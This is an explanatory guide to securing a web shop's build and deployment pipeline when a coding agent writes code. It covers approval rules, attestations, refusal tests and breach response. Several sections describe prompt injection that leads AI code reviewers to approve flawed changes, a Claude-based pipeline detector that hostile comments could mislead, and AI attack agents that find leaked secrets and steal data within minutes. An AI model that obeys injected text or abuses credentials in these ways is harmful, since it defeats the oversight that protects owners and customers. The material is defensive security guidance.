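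Several reports described these attestations as SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this, and the difference between Levels 2 and 3 is useful for judging the shop's own builds. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot alter a cache that another will use and no build step can reach the signing key. That isolation would have prevented the attack on TanStack's release through the cache.

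GitHub's attestations alone reach SLSA Level 2, and a build in a shared reusable workflow can reach Level 3. SLSA points out that this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow, which in the shop means the people who can change shop/release.

Even perfect isolation does not make the source harmless. If the coding agent adds a line that sends customers' addresses to an outside server and the reviewer overlooks it, the build will still produce an image from the right commit on main, through the right workflow, with a valid attestation.

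Version 1.2 of the SLSA framework adds records about the source, such as whether branch rules were active and whether a commit had its required reviews. A deploy job that required these records would reject a commit that had skipped review, but not one that a reviewer had approved by mistake. Rebuilding has a similar limit. If an independent party builds the same source on separate machines and gets a different result, something has interfered with one of the builds, but the results may still match if the source itself is malicious.

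### Reading an infrastructure plan

For shop/infra, the reviewer approves a plan, which is a list of changes to the cloud account. Terraform can save the plan to a file and later apply that exact file. The approval should include the file's digest, the commit and the cloud account. If the apply job calculated a new plan after the approval, it could make changes that nobody had read. If Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the saved file as stale, and the team needs a new plan and a new approval.

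The reviewer should look first for deletions and replacements. Terraform makes some changes by deleting a resource and creating a new one, which can erase the data in a database. The reviewer should then look for wider permissions, changed trust policies and new exposure to the internet. A plan may run to hundreds of lines, but Terraform can export it in a machine-readable format, so a job can list these changes first.

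The reviewer needs the Terraform definitions as well as the plan, because some values are not known until the plan is applied, and the plan does not show what an outside program will do if a definition runs one. The plan file can contain passwords, so only the reviewers and the apply job should be able to download it.

### The dispute over human approval

Many teams want a person to approve an agent's work before it reaches production, because agents have gone beyond their tasks even when no attacker was involved. A person can ask why a change exists and answer for the decision afterwards. Some teams must also follow the payment card security standard, which may well apply to a web shop and requires someone other than the author to approve a change.

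Opponents reply that approval slows releases without making them safer. Their main evidence comes from *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a report by Google's DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) research programme. The report examined formal processes in which a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, had to approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups. The report found no evidence that these processes were associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of releases that degrade the service and need a repair.

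The earlier book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, went further and called external approval worse than no approval process at all. The proposed explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes, so each release is larger, more likely to fail and harder to repair. Opponents of approval therefore prefer automatic tests, small releases and a fast way to restore the previous version.

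The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. DORA recruited the almost 1,000 respondents to the 2019 survey through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and they reported on their own organisations at a single point in time. Such a survey can show that two things occur together but is poor at showing which came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so poor performance may have caused some of the heavy processes.

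DORA's current guidance calls for a colleague to review changes during development, alongside automatic checks, and also says that no individual should control a change from end to end. The shop's rule that a colleague must approve each pull request matches DORA's recommendation for peer review. A release reviewer who works on the shop's code every week is more like that colleague than like a board that meets on Thursdays.

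The 2019 survey came before coding agents, so it doesn't cover the code they write. Its main measure of harm is also a poor match for the danger here, because a release that quietly copied customer data would not count as a failure if the website kept working.

DORA has since studied AI in software development. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises another finding, that AI increases how much teams deliver but often makes their software less stable. These findings concern AI use in general and do not settle which form of approval works best for agent-written changes.

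People draw different lessons from this research. Harvey's *AI is an Amplifier* (2026) argues that engineering leaders must move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. But the DevOps Paradox podcast *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises DORA's May 2026 report as warning that organisations without strong reviews amplify chaos when they adopt AI.

Newer figures support the argument from volume, although they come from companies that sell tools to software teams. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish trade-press article, reports LinearB's analysis of 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations, which found that agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as others. DX found that the average pull request had grown from 42 to 72 lines, and warns that reviewers are more likely to approve larger ones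 without careful review.

LinearB's data also gives some support for having people review agents' pull requests. In the best-performing organisations, teams merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Some of the rest were probably abandoned or still waiting, but if reviewers rejected even some of them, their review was useful.

The two sides mostly worry about different failures. Tests and a quick rollback work well against ordinary mistakes, which are frequent and usually visible, but poorly against misuse, which is rare and may not disrupt the service. A rollback also cannot recover customer data that has already left the system. It makes sense to focus the reviewers' limited attention on changes the team could not undo.

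### Choosing by consequence

DORA's guidance supports this kind of choice. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for closer scrutiny. For the shop, the rule could look like this:

| Change | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Page text, styles and ordinary program code | Automatic after the merge | The team can restore the previous image within minutes |
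| Workflows, build scripts, library lists and the Dockerfile | Independent approval | A change here can alter every later release |
| Permissions, trust policies and other infrastructure | Independent approval of the plan | A mistake can destroy data or open the account to outsiders |
| Database migrations, login and payment code | Independent approval | Restoring the old image does not restore data or money |
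| Published packages | Independent approval of each version | Other people install copies that the team cannot recall |

"Automatic" here means that nobody approves the deployment a second time. A colleague still has to approve the pull request, because even ordinary code can read customer data once it runs in production.

Requiring approval for only some releases can save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose agents double the shop's ten daily deployments to 20, and a careful reading takes ten minutes. Approving every release would take 200 minutes a day, and the reviewers would soon start to skim. If only one release in ten needs approval, they can read carefully in 20 minutes a day.

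When an environment has required reviewers, GitHub requires approval for every job that uses it. The team can also connect an outside service through custom protection rules, which are still in public preview, but every rule has to pass, so the service cannot waive the human approval. Routine releases therefore use a second environment, `production-routine`, which accepts deployments only from the main branch and has no reviewers. The deploy workflow in shop/release compares the new commit with the one now running and chooses an environment based on which files changed.

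The choice of environment should depend on a list of routine paths, and a change to anything else should go to a reviewer. A list of dangerous paths would miss a helper script in a directory nobody had thought about. The agent's description of its change must not affect the choice. The trust policy then accepts the subjects of both environments, and it must keep the condition that requires the deploy workflow in shop/release. Without that condition, any job on main with the ID-token permission could name the routine environment and avoid the reviewers.

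Automatic release also depends on a working rollback. The team can release a new version to a small share of visitors first, and have the pipeline restore the previous image if errors rise. The rollback should accept only a recent image digest that has already run in production, so it cannot bring back an old flaw.

### Approving a published package

npm's staged publishing provides an approval step for packages. According to npm's documentation, nobody can install a staged version until a maintainer passes a two-factor check to release it. Uploading a version to staging doesn't require this check, so automated pipelines can still run unattended, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) notes.

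The protection is strongest when the pipeline can only stage releases. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting a trusted publishing configuration to staging, so that npm rejects direct releases from that workflow. If TanStack had used this restriction, the attacker's 84 versions would have waited in a queue for a maintainer's approval instead of reaching users within minutes.

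Some npm tokens can currently publish without a two-factor check, which lets their holders skip this step. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that from around January 2027 these tokens will only be able to stage a version or read private packages.

The maintainer should still compare the staged file with the expected commit and its attestation before approving it, because a hostile version may differ from the last one by a single installation script. Anyone who can pass the maintainer's two-factor check can approve the release, so staging would give little protection in a case like axios, where the attacker took over a maintainer's account and may have controlled his computer.

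### Letting an agent request a deployment

Staging lets a pipeline ask for a release that it has no power to make. The shop can offer its coding agent the same arrangement for deployments, for instance so that the agent can try its merged work in a test account. The agent sends a request to a small service that the team runs:

```
{
  "commit": "<40-digit commit identifier>",
  "target": "test"
}
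```

The service accepts these two fields and no others. The agent cannot supply a command, a script, a web address or an image. For each request, the service:

1. confirms that the request came from the coding agent's account, and that this account may use the chosen target
2. checks that the commit is on main, has passed its tests and is newer than the one now running
3. looks up the image digest for that commit in its own records and verifies the attestation
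4. starts the deploy workflow with those values, and the environment's reviewers still have to approve if the change requires it
5. returns one word, such as "waiting", "deployed" or "refused".

Neither the agent nor the service ever holds a cloud credential. The service has permission to start one workflow, and the deploy job obtains its own short-lived session after the approval. The coding agent's token still has no write access to Actions, so the agent cannot start the workflow directly.

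This service is a deputy too, since it uses its own permission on the agent's behalf. The fixed fields keep the agent's influence small only if the service finds the other facts itself. If it accepted a digest from the agent, or relied on the agent's claim that the tests had passed, the agent would in effect direct the deployment. The service should also handle one request at a time and cap the number of requests per day, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise fill the reviewers' queue. The service returns a single word instead of the deployment log because the log might contain secrets.

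### Why a second AI reviewer does not count

If a team with too much to approve has another AI model review and approve changes before production, a hostile instruction that misled the coding agent may also mislead the reviewer. Both models read the same text, including code comments and issues. In the GitInject tests, a pull request's description was enough to persuade an AI reviewer to approve a flawed change.

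Suppose one kind of hostile text misleads each of two reviewers 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, it misleads both in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But if text that misleads the first reviewer also misleads the second 80% of the time, it misleads both in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of cases. That is 16 times as often, and only slightly better than the 5% rate for a single reviewer.

A model from a different company may have different weaknesses, which would lower the 80%. But it would still read what the attacker wrote, and the attacker could include an instruction for each model. Removing the pull request's description helps a little, but the reviewer still has to read the code, including comments and names that an outsider may have written.

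A human reviewer reads the same text and can also be misled, but she can check it against something the attacker did not write, for example by asking the developer whether they requested the change. An ordinary automatic check, such as a program that compares two digests, gives the same answer regardless of the surrounding text.

The shop can still use an AI reviewer if the reviewer may hold back a routine release and send it to a person but may not supply a required approval. If hostile text then misleads the reviewer, the release goes through the same checks as it would have without an AI reviewer.

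## Testing the separation, detecting a breach and revoking access

The separation in shop/web depends on settings in GitHub and in the cloud account, and an administrator can accidentally undo any of them while fixing something else. The team can check that the settings still work by using the coding agent's account to attempt actions that GitHub or the cloud should refuse.

### Five attempts that should fail

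To test the separation, a script should use the agent's credential to attempt actions that its permissions should block. If the team asks the agent to make the attempts, the model may decline, and the team could mistake its refusal for proof that the permissions work. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), the security company GitGuardian gave an AI attack agent a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, but the model declined to use them, so the experiment did not show whether they would have worked.

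The script should begin by pushing an ordinary text file to a test branch. If that fails, the token has probably expired, and the refusals that follow would not be evidence that the separation works.

Two of the attempts need a workflow that the agent cannot write, so a release reviewer adds one to main in advance. The workflow starts when anyone pushes a branch whose name begins with `agent/test-`, and its jobs run a few fixed steps without fetching any code from the repository.

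| Attempt | Expected refusal | Where to find the record | What to inspect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a changed comment in a workflow file | GitHub rejects the push because the app lacks the workflow permission | The script's output | The app's permissions, and which token the agent is using |
| Push a test branch whose job names the production environment | GitHub fails the job without asking a reviewer | The run's page in GitHub Actions | The environment's permitted branches |
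| Look in the agent's jobs for the two values needed to request an ID token | Both values are missing | The job's log | The permissions at the top of the workflow and under the job |
| Log in to the deploy role from the test branch | The cloud refuses the ID token | The job's log and the cloud's sign-in log | Every statement in the role's trust policy |
| Open a pull request, approve it and merge it | GitHub refuses the approval and the merge | The script's output and the pull request's page | The branch rules on main and their bypass list |

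GitHub's audit log mainly records changes that took effect, so it may have no entry for a refused push or approval. The team should save the script's output with the date and the account it used.

The second attempt should also target `production-routine`, which has no reviewers and relies more heavily on its branch restriction. If a reviewer receives a request to approve the test job, the test has failed even if she turns it down, because GitHub should have rejected the branch first.

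For the third attempt, a step in the `propose` job and another in the test job should print "present" or "missing" for each value, but never the value itself. The cloud's log will have no entry for this attempt, because no request reaches the cloud.

The fourth attempt needs a job with the ID-token permission, and if it succeeds, that job will have a working deployment session. So the team should try it first on a role with the same trust policy but no permissions, then on the real role with a job that stops immediately after logging in.

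A refusal doesn't show which condition worked. An ID token from the test branch has the wrong subject, branch and workflow, so the cloud would still refuse it if two of those three conditions were missing. A release reviewer can test the workflow condition separately by starting a job on main in shop/web that names `production-routine`. That job's token has the correct subject and branch, so only the condition requiring the workflow in shop/release can stop it.

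In the fifth attempt, the merge tests the shop's settings better than the approval does, because GitHub never lets an author approve their own pull request. The test should change only a line of text that has no effect on the shop, because a successful merge would start a deployment.

The team should repeat the tests after changing a workflow, an environment, a branch rule, an app's permissions or a trust policy. It should also repeat them after adding an agent, renaming a repository or learning that GitHub's defaults have changed. A weekly automatic run would catch changes that nobody reported, and it should raise an alarm if any attempt succeeds.

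### Matching cloud sessions to approved runs

Between tests, the team can look for unapproved deployments by comparing the cloud's list of every session opened for the deploy role with GitHub's list of every deploy run. The GitHub list includes each run's commit, start and end times, and the person who approved the release or, for a routine change, the pull request.

AWS records each login with an ID token in CloudTrail, its log of account activity, under the name `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. Google Cloud records these logins only if an administrator has turned on data access logs for them. Azure stores sign-ins by programs separately from sign-ins by people. *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* (TobyG, 2026) lists `AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs` and `AADManagedIdentitySignInLogs` alongside the general `SigninLogs`. A search of `SigninLogs` alone could miss the pipeline's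 sign-ins.

The subject of the shop's deploy job doesn't contain a branch or run number, so the team needs another way to match a session to its run. On AWS, the job can put the run number in the session name, which CloudTrail records. A hostile job could copy a real number, so the team should also check that the session began while that run was active and that no two sessions use the same number.

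With ten deployments a day, the shop should see ten sessions. The exceptions suggest where to look:

| Mismatch | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A session without a run | Somebody deleted the run, or used a stolen ID token elsewhere |
| Two sessions for one run | Another step in the deploy job requested its own session |
| A run without a session | The deployment failed, or it used an old credential |
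| A run without an approval | An administrator bypassed the rules, or someone changed them |
| A change to the service without a session | Another account can deploy |

The team should also check that the digest of the image each session deployed matches the digest in the approved run, because a session from a genuine run could still have deployed a different image.

Cloud logs are especially useful when an attacker deletes the evidence on GitHub. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen tokens to plant workflows on new branches and deleted each run seconds after it finished. CloudTrail still showed the victims' workflows assuming AWS roles from those branches. Wiz, which discovered the campaign, recommends searching for the branch names in the subjects of cloud logins. That search will miss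 any job that named an environment, because the login subject for those jobs doesn't include the branch name.

GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories for approval since 28 July 2026. Every public Gheist run that Wiz examined was still on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. This protection does not cover private repositories, so they need their own monitoring. The team can have GitHub send a message whenever a run starts or finishes, and can store the messages where neither developers nor agents can delete them.

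A sign-in record also doesn't show everything that a session read. While investigating a flaw in an Azure service, TobyG found that most customers could not tell from their logs whether anyone had read their secrets, because the attackers' likely route left no entries in those logs. The shop should turn on access logging for its secret store before it has a suspected breach to investigate.

### How wfx-loot used stolen accounts

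On 10 November 2026, an attacker began using stolen GitHub credentials to push secret-stealing code into other people's projects. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido, which named the campaign wfx-loot, counted 4,837 compromised accounts. The attacker had used them to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test whether the stolen credentials gave write access. The malicious code then ran in more than 1,800 repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives a later figure of about 1,970, counting only publicly visible cases.

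The attacker put the code in an existing workflow, in a new workflow on a temporary branch, or in a script that runs when npm installs packages. Within a minute, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the run and its logs. Often the only trace was a missing run number in the workflow's history, which a simple script can check for.

The code collected stored secrets, cloud credentials and keys for AI services. It could also exchange a job's ID token for a cloud session and use that session to create long-lived AWS keys, according to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud*. When it had enough permission, it rewrote an AWS role's trust policy to accept any AWS account, and added federated credentials to Azure applications. Both changes still allow access after the victim replaces every secret.

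If the attacker stole an ordinary developer's account at the shop, the workflow restriction on the agent's token would not help, because developers can still add workflows to their own branches. Such a workflow could give itself permission to request an ID token, but the cloud would reject the token because its subject would contain the branch name. The attacker would also find no cloud key in the repository's secrets, but could still take the source code and write to unprotected branches. A release reviewer's account would be more dangerous because it can approve changes.

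Attackers may steal access from a connected service instead of a developer's machine. StepSecurity traced some of the tokens in this campaign to the hosting company Fly.io's GitHub app, which could act for any user who had connected their account. The shop's inventory should therefore include connected apps that act for its developers.

### Elastic's detector for pipeline changes

Elastic, which sells search and security software, released an open-source tool in 2026 to detect suspicious changes to pipelines. The tool, cicd-abuse-detector, works on GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps. It starts when someone opens a pull request or a push reaches a protected branch, and then goes through four stages:

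1. It selects changed files that can affect the pipeline, such as workflows, Dockerfiles, package lists and deploy scripts. It takes up to 10,000 characters of changes from each file, so that a long harmless change in one file cannot crowd out a dangerous change in another.
2. It searches the changes for more than 50 warning signs, including new references to stored secrets and the `pull_request_target` trigger.
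3. It sends the changes, the warning signs and details about the author and commit to Claude, which returns a verdict with a severity, a level of confidence and its evidence.
4. It sends an alert and, if the team has chosen a severity threshold, can fail the pull request's check.

Unlike a fixed pattern, Claude can take context into account. For example, the same download command may fetch a well-known tool or send data to a stranger's server. But whoever proposes the change also writes most of what Claude reads, and a hostile instruction in a comment might cause it to classify the change as harmless. Elastic cites the HackerBot-Claw campaign of February 2026, which used prompt injection against code reviewers based on Claude.

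This risk matters more because Elastic treats the warning signs as advice for Claude, not as rules that determine the verdict. Whatever Claude concludes, it would be safer to send some changes to a person, such as a new job with the ID-token permission or a file over the 10,000-character limit.

The detector can also expose secrets. Its job holds a model key, reads text from outsiders and posts alerts, so it has all three of the capabilities that should not be combined under the Agents Rule of Two. The job also runs Claude Code, and Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a file-reading flaw in that agent. The team should keep the key outside the agent's container and have a separate job post the alerts.

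Elastic supplies 19 malicious and four harmless examples, with automated tests for its warning signs. The malicious examples imitate known incidents, so they provide little evidence of how well the detector would catch new methods. Four harmless examples are too few to estimate the detector's false alarm rate. Even if it cleared all four, the formula applied earlier to the GitInject results would put the upper limit on that rate at 3.84 / 7.84, or 49%.

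By default, the detector would miss a workflow pushed to a temporary branch without a pull request, which was one of wfx-loot's methods. For shop/web, it is useful as an extra check on changes waiting for review. Like the shop's other AI reviewers, it may hold a change back but not approve one.

### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) explains how attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets and then act inside the organisations that owned them. ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing framework in which AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses.

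In one case, an agent found a leaked secret, used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as the application the secret belonged to, and began extracting data from Azure Key Vault, a store for secrets. Help Net Security reports that this took five minutes from the start of the search. Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the Key Vault interface, but the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later without human help.

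Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security attributes the intrusion to a tool called ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft linked the intrusion only to agentic software in general. Five minutes is still a sensible time to plan for, because the shop cannot count on a slower attacker.

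People alone are unlikely to respond that quickly. If an alarm takes one minute and the developer on call needs ten more to open her laptop and log in, an attacker this fast will have been taking data for six minutes. CloudTrail typically takes about five minutes to deliver an event to its log files, so a program that waits for those files may also be too late. AWS can pass events directly to an alarm, which is usually faster. The deploy role's narrow permissions have to limit the damage in the first few minutes, and an automatic response can limit it afterwards.

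Agents like ARTEX are often easy to notice. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may be stealthier.

A decoy credential gives a clearer signal, because no legitimate program needs to use it. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that the company, which sells decoys, ran ARTEX 59 times in AWS. Every run touched a decoy, and most did so within five minutes. Some of those alarms might come too late to prevent a theft as fast as the one Microsoft observed, but decoy alarms are reliable enough to trigger an automatic response.

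### The order of response

If the team finds a session it cannot explain, or a decoy raises an alarm, it should work in this order:

1. **Stop the runs.** Turn off GitHub Actions in shop/web and shop/release, cancel every running or waiting job, and suspend the account or app that the attacker used.
2. **Block the trust policy.** Change it so that no ID token from GitHub qualifies. The cloud will then reject even tokens that GitHub has already issued. The administrator needs a cloud login that does not depend on GitHub.
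3. **End the live sessions.** Remove the power of credentials that the cloud has already issued.
4. **Replace the stored secrets.** Create new ones, disable the old ones at the services that accept them, and confirm that the old ones no longer work.
5. **Check the published artifacts.** Find out whether the attacker released anything.

The order matters because an attacker can undo some steps if the team takes them too early. If the team ends the sessions before blocking the trust policy, a hostile job could open a new session seconds later. If it replaces the secrets while a session is still active, the attacker might be able to read the replacements. Two people can do the first two steps at the same time.

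### Why existing sessions survive

The cloud checks the trust policy only when a job exchanges its ID token for a temporary credential. That credential has its own expiry time, and the cloud checks it and the role's permissions on each request. Blocking access in the trust policy therefore prevents new sessions but doesn't end existing ones. If an attacker opened a one-hour session and the team changed the policy five minutes later, the session would still have 55 minutes left.

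To end a session sooner, the team usually has to take away the permissions behind it. The method depends on the cloud:

| Cloud | Stop new sessions | End existing sessions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Change the role's trust policy | Add a rule to the role that denies every action to sessions issued before a chosen time |
| Google Cloud | Disable the identity provider | Disable the whole workload identity pool, and remove the roles of any service account the job used |
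| Azure | Delete the federated credential | Remove the application's role assignments, and any separate access it has to secret stores |

**AWS** has a button in its console that adds the rule with the current time. The rule looks like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {
      "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-03T14:20:00Z"
    }
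  }
}
```

The revocation affects every session of the role from before that time, including legitimate deployments. It doesn't affect any session the attacker used that role to open in a second role, or any long-lived key the attacker created, so those must be revoked separately.

In **Google Cloud**, tokens that have already been issued keep working after an administrator disables the provider. Disabling the pool that contains the provider stops them, but any unexpired tokens will work again if she re-enables the pool. Many jobs exchange the first token for a service account's token, so she also has to remove that account's roles.

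**Azure** access tokens usually last about an hour, and deleting the federated credential does not cancel them. Microsoft can revoke some tokens early, but only some of its services support this for tokens issued to programs. Removing the role assignments is more dependable, although the change can take several minutes to take effect across Azure.

On AWS, a small program can automatically take the first step in revoking access by attaching a prepared deny-all policy to the deploy role. This blocks existing and new sessions together. The program should have permission to attach only that policy, because if it could write any policy, it could also give the role more power. A false alarm would stop deployments until someone investigated, but customers could keep shopping because the running website uses a different role.

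The team should rehearse revoking access in a test account. It can open a session, revoke the session's access and measure how long the session keeps working.

### Replacing secrets and checking releases

Deleting a secret from the code does not revoke it. In GitGuardian's experiment, the agent recovered an AWS key that a developer had supposedly removed one commit after adding it. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that an attacker used Microsoft's GitHub Actions secrets to publish malicious Python packages in May 2026. Microsoft removed the packages but apparently never replaced the stolen secrets, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

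The team should replace every credential that the affected machine could reach, even if the workflow never named it. After attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy in March, Microsoft (2026) found that their code had searched runners for cloud keys in environment variables, for a service account's key file, and for Kubernetes credentials. On AWS, the code also requested credentials from the machine's metadata service.

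Replacing secrets does not remove access that the attacker has added. The administrator should look for new keys, users and federated credentials, and compare every trust policy with a copy saved before the attack. In another intrusion that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the attacker tried to keep access without the stolen user accounts by adding a credential to an application. The attempt failed because the attacker lacked permission. The shop's deploy role likewise cannot edit trust policies or extend its own access.

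Finally, the team should list every image and package released since the earliest time the attacker could have had access, which may be long before the alarm. The team can compare each release's digest with the one in an approved run, then read the source changes for those runs. In the wfx-loot campaign, automatic publishing carried the malicious code into one PHP package and two versions of a Go module.

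If the attacker could have changed a build, the team should rebuild from a reviewed commit on fresh machines without a cache. It should withdraw any malicious package and tell users which versions to remove. It should also rerun the five refusal tests before turning deployments back on, because an urgent repair can easily leave a setting looser than before.
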